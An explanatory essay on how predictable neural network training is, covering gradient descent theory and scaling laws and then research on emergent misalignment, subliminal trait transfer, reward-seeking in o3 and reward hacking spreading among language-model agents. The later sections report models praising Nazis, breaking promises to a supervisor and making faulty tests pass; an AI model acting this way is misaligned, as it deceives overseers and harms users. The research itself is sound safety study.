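Training usually starts from random weights and tries to lower the loss, which measures the network's errors on the training data. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, *t* counts the steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Suppose there is one weight and the loss is (θ − 3)², so the gradient is 2(θ − 3). With η at 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, covering a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 at every step. After *n* steps it is at 3 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

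The same equation describes a network with billions of weights, but the gradient for each weight then depends on all the others. Simon and colleagues regard this complexity as the main obstacle to a theory. They point out that physicists often have to infer a system's equations of motion from observations, whereas in deep learning the equations are known from the start.

### A network with an exact solution

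The smallest network in which the weights affect each other has two of them. It multiplies its input by *a* and the result by *b*, and it should learn to multiply by *s* overall. If the loss is ½(*s* − *ab*)² and the steps are small, gradient descent follows

d*a*/d*t* = η*b*(*s* − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = η*a*(*s* − *ab*).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations. Both *a*² and *b*² change at the rate 2η*ab*(*s* − *ab*), so the difference between them never changes, and weights that start equal stay equal. Their product *u* = *ab* then changes at the rate 2η*u*(*s* − *u*), which gives

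*u*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1)*e*^(−2η*st*)),

where *u*₀ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so two tiny weights hardly change at first. Growth then speeds up, and it slows again as the error disappears. The product is halfway to *s* after ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)/(2η*s*) steps.

If *s* is 1, η is 0.01 and *u*₀ is 0.001, the network is less than 1% of the way there after 100 steps. It reaches 10% after about 235 steps, 50% after 345 and 90% after 455. The formula gives the time of this rise in advance, though someone who watched only the first 100 steps might conclude that the network could not learn the task. Making *u*₀ ten times smaller delays the rise by about 115 steps.

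Larger linear networks have many units in each layer, but every unit still only multiplies and adds. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, all that matters about the data is a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits this table into separate patterns, each with its own strength *s*. From suitable starting weights the patterns do not interact, and the network learns each along its own S-shaped curve. With η and *u*₀ as before, the strong patterns come first:

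| Strength of pattern | Steps until half learned |
|---|---|
| 2 | 190 |
| 1 | 345 |
| 0.5 | 621 |

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items, related like the branches of a family tree, with 1,000 features each. Networks that started from small random weights closely followed the predicted curves, although such weights do not exactly meet the formula's assumptions. Networks with nonlinear units also followed the curves closely, but the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task.

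### Nonlinear units and infinite width

A stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer, because the matrices multiply into one. Practical networks therefore apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit then responds to only some inputs, and the set it responds to shifts as the weights change. The table of correlations no longer contains everything that matters about the data, and the patterns no longer develop separately. Theorists have solved several special cases with nonlinear units, but Simon and colleagues report that no general framework has emerged.

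Researchers can simplify the problem by letting the number of units in each layer grow without limit, much as physicists derive the gas laws by assuming infinitely many particles. The result depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose 10,000 units each contribute +1 or −1 times a weight of about 1, and the network divides the total by 100, the square root of the number of units. Moving every weight by 0.01 in the helpful direction changes the output by 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1. The network can therefore learn a great deal while each weight changes by only 1%.

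In the lazy regime, a network's weights move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them. Training with squared error then reduces to a form of linear regression, which has a known formula. Theorists can use this formula to accurately predict the network's average error on new data. But the hidden units of a lazy network barely change what they respond to, whereas practical networks learn useful features of the data. The theory therefore often overestimates how much data a practical network needs.

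If the network divides the total by 10,000 instead, each weight has to move by about 1 to have the same effect, and the units do learn new features. In this rich regime, theorists can follow the distribution of the units without tracking each one, but they seldom get a simple formula. Many of them believe that practical networks approximate infinite ones, but nobody has yet stated this belief precisely enough to prove it.

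### The edge of stability

Large steps cause a different problem. If the loss is ½*Sx*², where *S* is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies *x* by 1 − η*S*, where η is the step size. Training diverges if *S* is above 2/η, which is 200 when η is 0.01. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so *x* changes sign at each step but shrinks towards zero. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, and *x* grows more than a hundredfold in size in 50 steps.

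A network's sharpness is its curvature in the steepest direction. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with η at 0.01, and its sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. By the calculation above, training should then have failed. The weights began to swing and the loss rose for a while, but then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. Similar episodes followed for the rest of training, while the loss fell in the long run.

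*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) uses an example with two weights, *x* and *y*, where the loss is ½(*y* + *x*)*x*² − 0.01(*x* + *y*) and the learning rate η is 0.3. When *x* is near zero, the sharpness is *y*, and the stability limit is 2/0.3, or about 6.67. Each step changes *y* by 0.3 × (0.01 − *x*²/2), so at first *y* rises by about 0.003 a step. Once *y* passes 6.67, *x* starts to swing between positive and negative values. Swings in either direction push *y* down because the change in *y* depends on *x*², and *y* falls whenever *x*² exceeds 0.02. In the long run *y* stays near 6.67, so *x*² must average 0.02, which gives the typical size of the swings without having to follow any of them.

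The central flow applies the same reasoning to a whole network. When one direction is at the limit, the equation is

d*w*/d*t* = −η[∇*L*(*w*) + ½σ²∇*S*(*w*)],

where *w* is the smoothed path of the weights, *S* is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. At the limit, σ² takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further. Usually the weights swing in several directions at once, and their exact path is often chaotic. The flow needs only the averages of the squares and products of the swings, and Cohen and colleagues found that it closely matched the smoothed path and loss of a variety of practical networks. As in rock-paper-scissors, the time average is easier to predict than the path.

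The central flow is an equation that researchers have to solve numerically, not a closed-form solution. It also assumes that every step uses all the training data, whereas developers of large models use a small sample at each step. Cohen and colleagues derived it by informal reasoning. Berthier derives it more systematically for losses shaped like a steep-sided valley, but describes the result as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence and notes that it fails in some artificial cases. The theory does not explain why sharpness rises.

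### Settings that transfer from small models to large ones

Developers must choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training starts. Trying many values on a very large model would cost too much. Under the usual conventions, they also can't copy the best learning rate from a small model, because the best rate falls as the layers get wider.

The analysis of infinite width led to a solution called maximal update parametrisation, or μP. It scales the learning rates and starting weights by powers of the width, so that units keep learning features at any width. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant as the network widens. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that developers could tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) later proved, for the simple case of linear networks, that the best learning rate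 approaches a constant above zero as width increases.

This method predicts a good setting but not the path of training. It is less reliable when developers change something other than width, and *Tensor Programs V* itself describes transfer between networks of different depths as fragile. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research that found transfer works mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

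### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

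where *C* is the compute and *c* is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small training runs.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the best-known early study, left out the floor and found an exponent *b* of about 0.05. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies that leave out the floor find about the same value. With this exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

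OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the final loss of GPT-4 on a collection of the company's own code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the forecast was highly accurate, and that the company made it shortly after training began, from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Companies have little reason to publish forecasts that fail, so a forecast registered in advance is better evidence. Marin, a group that develops language models in the open, registered one for a model with 25 billion weights, trained on 628 billion tokens with 10²³ operations. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the full run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. With a scaling-law exponent of 0.05, a 300-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 25%, so the error was much smaller than the change being forecast.

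The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The largest prediction error was 0.66%. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends the approach from the final loss to the loss throughout training, provided the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights.

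These forecasts take much less compute than running the full system, but nobody derives them from the specification alone. Researchers must first train smaller models, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors in the measured exponent matter more the further the forecast extrapolates. An error of 0.01 changes the predicted loss above the floor by about 6% at 300 times the compute, and by about 10% at 10,000 times. A change in the data or the training method can also alter the curve itself.

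*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more sceptical. It cites a review that found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable. The 2020 study found smooth power laws but made a mistake that had practical consequences. It implied that developers with 100 times more compute should make their models about 29 times larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also found smooth power laws, but they put the figure at about ten, with much more of the compute going to extra data.

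### The boundary between success and failure

Some features of training seem hard to predict even in tiny networks. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a network with 16 hidden units from the same starting weights and on the same data, changing only the learning rates of its two layers. When the runs are plotted with one learning rate on each axis, a boundary separates those that converged from those in which the loss grew without limit. Magnifying this boundary kept revealing new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude.

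*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which finds similar boundaries in transformers, notes that Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had fractal dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a set that fills the plane has dimension 2. The higher the dimension, the less it helps to know the learning rates more precisely. With a smooth boundary, ten times the precision shrinks the area where the outcome is uncertain to a tenth of its size. With a dimension of 1.55, the area shrinks only to about a third, and with 1.98 it shrinks by less than 5%.

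The boundary was fractal even for a linear network and for a network with a single training example. This is consistent with the exact solution above, which assumes small steps, because training diverges only when steps are large. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) obtains a fractal boundary just by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss.

How much this unpredictability matters depends on how close a developer's settings are to the boundary between successful and failed training. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify and points out that some parts of the boundary are not fractal. Far from the boundary, a small change in the learning rate does not decide whether training succeeds. But the best settings are often close to it, so developers who want the fastest training have reason to choose settings whose outcome is hardest to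 predict.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. Critics object that it has little bearing on the largest language models. The exact solutions cover linear or infinitely wide networks, researchers found scaling laws by measurement, and engineers could have found much of μP with a toy model or by trial and error.

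The group concedes that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning, and expects a theory of large language models to take considerable time. But it argues that partial theories are already useful, citing scaling laws, μP, some newer training algorithms, and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Scaling laws are a weak example, since theorists cannot yet explain their exponents. μP is a better one, because theorists used the limit of infinite width to work out how training settings should change with width, and developers now use the result.

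Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. Some critics think the field needs a theory of data, because networks succeed only by exploiting structure in their training data. The group agrees but thinks researchers also need to explain how a network learns that structure.

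Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026 the group thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve the problem, but that depends on how quickly AI improves. The group also replied that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI, which holds even if AI discovers the theory.

For anyone interested in how models behave, the most serious objection to learning mechanics is that it describes only their weights and losses. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare their subject to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect the three fields to support one another, but they do not claim to derive the psychology from the physics.

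### From loss to behaviour

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in test scores. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right. As its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Marin found that scores stayed near chance for its models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations, although the probabilities these models gave to correct answers were improving smoothly.

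The group therefore forecasts scores in two steps. It predicts the probabilities from the compute, then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that one step can be enough. With a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, a formula with two adjustable numbers described test accuracy for models of up to 17 billion weights. But the relation between scale and score can change, or even reverse, when developers use different data or a different task.

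These methods also need an existing test, and no test covers everything a model might do. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, stresses that two models can have the same loss, or even behave identically on the training data, and still behave differently once people use them.

The loss is an average, so rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose two models differ only in one kind of situation, which accounts for one token in a million, and one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 there while the other gives it 0.01. Their losses differ by ln(90)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000045. If the loss is 2.5, a forecast error of 0.2% is 0.005, about a thousand times larger. Even a forecast as good as Marin's therefore couldn't distinguish the two models, although one of them almost always gets that situation wrong.

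## Fine-tuned language models: behaviour that experts did not expect

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, for instance to make it better at a particular kind of coding. The loss on the new examples usually falls as expected, but the model's answers to unrelated questions may also change. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment and first reported in February 2025, training on insecure code led a model to recommend violence and praise Nazi ideology.

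### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and its follow-ups. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that contained only code with a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. The code in one response copied a file, as the user had asked, but also let everyone on the computer alter the copy. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

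The researchers then asked the original and fine-tuned models eight questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones. The original model gave no harmful answers. The fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time, including advice to hire a hitman and claims that AI should enslave humans.

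Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code as the model in the main experiment, but the users in its training data asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The third is the most informative because its training data differed from the main experiment's only in the users' requests.

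The rate of harmful answers was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Other researchers found that it rose with model size in two of three families of open models. The rate also depended on the format of the question. Some models seemed unaffected until researchers asked them to write their answers as strings in the programming language Python, which made the questions look more like the training data. Those models would have passed a safety test that used only ordinary questions.

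### How surprised researchers were

Before releasing the first version of the paper, Betley's group asked other researchers to rate how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers found highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

The survey is better evidence than surprise reported after hearing a result, because the participants did not know which results were real. But a rating of surprise is not a probability, and the group chose the alternatives on the list. The survey also measured researchers' expectations in early 2025, which a better theory might have changed.

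### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Betley and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on the intention its training examples imply, as well as on their content. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writer, and it can predict a text better if it infers what kind of writer produced it. Suppose that a careful programmer leaves a security flaw in 5% of programs and a malicious one in 80%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 16. If those odds start at one in a million, they are about even after five flawed programs.

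The calculation also fits the control in which users asked for flawed code. A careful programmer would also have supplied flawed code when asked, so those examples are no evidence of malice. A third kind of writer, who is helpful in general but careless about security, would leave flaws in 80% of programs, just as the malicious writer would. The examples can't distinguish these two writers, so the odds between them stay where the model's training before fine-tuning set them. Even in this simplified account, therefore, the 6,000 examples do not determine how the model will answer other questions, and gradient descent only loosely resembles such a calculation.

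Other researchers looked for the cause inside the networks. A group at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders, which pick out simpler features in a network's activity much as crosscoders do. They found that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other groups found directions in the network's activity that they could add or subtract to make misaligned answers more or less common. These interventions show that the features help to produce the behaviour, but not why training strengthens a broad feature when a narrow one would fit the examples.

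Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one subject, but only if training also penalises changes elsewhere. According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), the general solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one, is more robust to small disturbances and has more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text.

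A small example shows how gradient descent could favour the general solution. Suppose two weights, *g* and *n*, can both make the model write insecure code, and the training examples require 3*g* + *n* = 1. The weight *g* controls general malice, while *n* affects only code. If both start at zero, gradient descent changes *g* three times as fast because *g* has three times as much effect, and training ends with *g* at 0.3 and *n* at 0.1. General malice then contributes 0.9 of the required total. On questions that don't involve code, *n* has no effect but the 0.9 remains. Setting *g* to 0 and *n* to 1 would have fitted the training examples equally well, but it would have taken a larger change to the weights.

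*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes a model's earlier safety training. This may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues found misalignment even in a base model, one that had never had such training. (They advise caution about the exact rates, because they had to embed the questions in code and some answers were hard to classify.)

### Predictions made in advance

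These accounts were proposed after the result they explain, so new predictions are a better test of them. If the implied intention matters, bad behaviour should spread less when the training prompts openly ask for it. Several groups tested this in 2025, using a method called inoculation prompting. In an Anthropic study, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. The method does not fully solve the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread.

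Researchers have also used internal features to predict the effects of fine-tuning. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues identified the direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. They then calculated how far a set of training examples would push the network in that direction. From this they could predict fairly well, before any fine-tuning, which data sets would strengthen the trait.

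Both predictions were correct, but neither was based on the specification alone. Chen and colleagues had to run the model on the training data to measure its activity. Nobody seems to have derived the rate of harmful answers, or the reason it was more than twice as high in GPT-4.1 as in GPT-4o.

### Traits that survive filtering

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing training examples that show an unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent it. They studied versions of Google's Gemini trained on responses written by another model, the teacher. The traits they tried to remove included confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with those of a different teacher removed both behaviours. Deleting the prompts and their responses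 did not, so the new responses must have counteracted the behaviours. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the traits after filtering.

One of their seven hypotheses is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model on those lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals.

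Analysis can explain part of this. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student with its weights changed by a small amount Δ. On any input, the two outputs differ by about *g*·Δ, where *g* lists how strongly each weight affects the student's output. If the student learns to imitate the teacher by gradient descent on half the squared difference, each step changes its weights by about η(*g*·Δ)*g*, where η is the step size. The component of this change along Δ is proportional to (*g*·Δ)², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, so long as the steps are small. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. This result explains why filtering by subject can fail, but not how strongly a particular trait will transfer.

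*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar effect when a model in training receives only scores from a judge model. The researchers scored each response with two judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and half the difference between them. The difference made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, yet removing it stopped the trait from passing to the trained model. In some cases, changing only the sentence that described the persona also stopped the transfer, and nothing the researchers measured in the starting model explained why some wordings transferred the trait more strongly than others.

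In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. A month later, another group found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen the harmful effect.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Betley and colleagues took the word "emergent" from an earlier debate about language models, where it describes behaviour that appears only in models above a certain size or ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did much better. GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extrapolating from smaller models.

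Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring produced most of the jumps, just as steady progress on single tokens gives a sudden rise in answers with all ten tokens right. To see how this looks as compute grows, suppose the loss on each digit of a ten-digit answer halves whenever compute grows tenfold. If the loss is 2 at first, the chance of getting a digit right is *e*⁻², or about 14%. If mistakes on different digits are independent, the results are:

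| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Average digits right, out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | Almost never |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 54% |

If only completely correct answers count, the first three models score almost zero and then scores rise rapidly. A small test would make the rise look even more abrupt, because with 100 questions the third model has about an even chance of getting none right.

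Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

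Their argument explains many of the jumps, but the jumps can still matter. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, so the harsh score can be the one that matters to users. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found that on some tasks performance stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores. A smooth score helps a forecaster only if someone has already chosen it and measured it on smaller models.

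### Forecasting test scores

Such measurements can allow good forecasts of test scores. Besides GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI forecast how often the model would solve programming problems, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecasts were accurate at most levels of difficulty but too high for the easiest problems. Extrapolation failed on a test of judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. OpenAI reported that earlier models did worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

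Forecasts can also use the early part of the same training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the most important part of the weight changes during reinforcement learning grows roughly linearly. Across 13 models and ten training algorithms, the researchers estimated the final weights from a short early stretch of training. The estimated models kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance, and this method made training up to 2.5 times faster.

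Developers could test such an estimated model for unwanted behaviour before the real run ends. But the result concerns reasoning scores, and an estimated model that matches the real one on those might still lack one of its rare traits. Developers would also have to know which behaviour to test for, and before 2025 few people would have asked whether a coding assistant that wrote insecure code had also become hostile to humans.

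### Measuring reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can leave it unclear what a model has learned to pursue. In an earlier experiment, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. Language models are often rewarded according to scores from a grader, which is a program or another model. A language model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

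Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and the developers another. For the other copy, they stated the reverse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers define the grader gap as

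rate(*f*, if the grader prefers *f*) − rate(*f*, if the developers prefer *f*),

where *f* is a style of code and the rate is how often the model uses it. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

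| Version of o3 | Promise broken, if the documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken, if they state that it rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On coding style too, the gap tended to grow during training when one of the two parties was the grader. It stayed fairly flat when the documents contrasted other parties, such as users and developers, so the growth does not just reflect greater obedience to anyone the documents mention. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. A model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 before the training.

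These measurements of existing models would support a forecast for other models only if reinforcement learning had the same effect on them, and the first evidence suggests that it may not. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training was probably much shorter and less varied than o3's, which may explain the difference, but a single comparison cannot establish that.

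### Equations for how traits spread

A theory of why traits spread would indicate when to expect reward-seeking. The replicator equation from rock-paper-scissors gives the simplest version. Suppose a share *p* of a model's responses have some trait, and these earn an average reward of *r*₁ while the others earn *r*₀. If training favours responses in proportion to their reward, then

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

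The right-hand side is the covariance between having the trait and earning reward, which measures how much the two vary together. The trait spreads as long as it is more common in the responses that earn more, even if it doesn't cause the higher reward. If it starts in 1% of responses and the difference in reward is 0.1, it reaches 50% after about 46 units of time. If the difference is 0.01, it takes about 460.

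This equation treats each task separately, but training on one task changes the weights that a model uses for all the others. *Physics of RL* includes this effect in a similar mathematical model with two ways of earning reward. One is to use local tricks, each useful for a single task. The other is to reason about what the grader will reward, which may help on many tasks. Both can improve with practice, and practice on one task can carry over to others.

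Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps shared equally among *n* tasks. A local trick benefits only from the steps on its own task, but the model learns it five times as fast. Reasoning about the grader benefits from those steps and, at one fifth of the strength, from all the others. With ten tasks, the trick gets the equivalent of 500 steps of practice and reasoning about the grader gets 280. With 100 tasks, the trick gets 50 and reasoning about the grader gets 208. The two are equal at 21 tasks, so in this example more varied training favours reward-seeking even though the total training is the same.

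*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion by simulation, provided that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local tricks. Even if such reasoning is very rare at first, sufficiently varied training can make it dominant. But the post describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. For example, it sorts every response into one of two kinds and assumes that progress with local tricks does not help a model that reasons about the grader. Readers of the post objected that arithmetic and general reasoning also carry over between tasks. Varied training should therefore favour those skills too, and they may leave reward-seeking with little advantage.

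On 3 December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more formal framework called trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains that the framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified it on several reinforcement learning methods and on models of different sizes.

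Such tests can show that the equations account for how a trait spread in those runs. To predict the next run, researchers also need values for the equations, such as how much extra reward the trait earns on each task and how far its effects carry over. The code and the training data do not contain these values, so researchers have to estimate them by running the model.

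## Groups of agents: behaviour absent when each is tested alone

A researcher who had measured every trait of a model might still not know how several copies of it would behave together, because each copy's environment would include the others. The trading and pricing programs posed the same problem.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At every later step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the arena, there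 were no other rewards, so agents earned nothing for using a box or a ramp.

The agents began by moving at random and learned by playing one another. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the last figure in this table, and the others come from the paper:

| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
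| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Each strategy made the next one worth learning. While hiders only ran away, a seeker had little to gain from a ramp. Once hiders stayed in forts, a seeker who used a ramp to get in halfway through the 144 scored steps received 1 instead of −1 on each of the remaining 72, a gain of 144 points. The hiders lost the same amount, which gave them a reason to lock the ramps away.

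A designer could have predicted the first four stages, and according to Quanta Magazine, they did not surprise the team. Baker and colleagues expected the fourth to be the last. The fifth, which they call box surfing, depends on a detail of the simulator. Agents can push themselves along whether or not they are touching the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them even if they are standing on it. These rules were in the code, so someone could have deduced that box surfing was possible by asking what an agent can do on top of a box. But there are many such questions, and answering this one would not have shown whether the seekers would discover the move, or that it would take them 380 million games.

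The sequence also depended on the training conditions. Only four stages appeared when the researchers removed the walls, and only two when they also limited each team to one agent. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

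### How cheating spreads between language models

Agents based on language models can influence one another without further training, because they read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments using agents that ran on six frontier models, the most capable kind. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, with each agent counted once per round. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, analysis and predictions beforehand.

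Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and required them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent submitted a correct program, which failed the faulty test, or reported the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example with a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

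Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the previous round's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These teammates were live agents, so part of the difference could come from the problems. A problem that is easy to cheat on would lead to more cheats in the record and also to more cheating by the agents who read it. In other experiments, Vaid therefore planted the cheats. The table shows how often agents then cheated:

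| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

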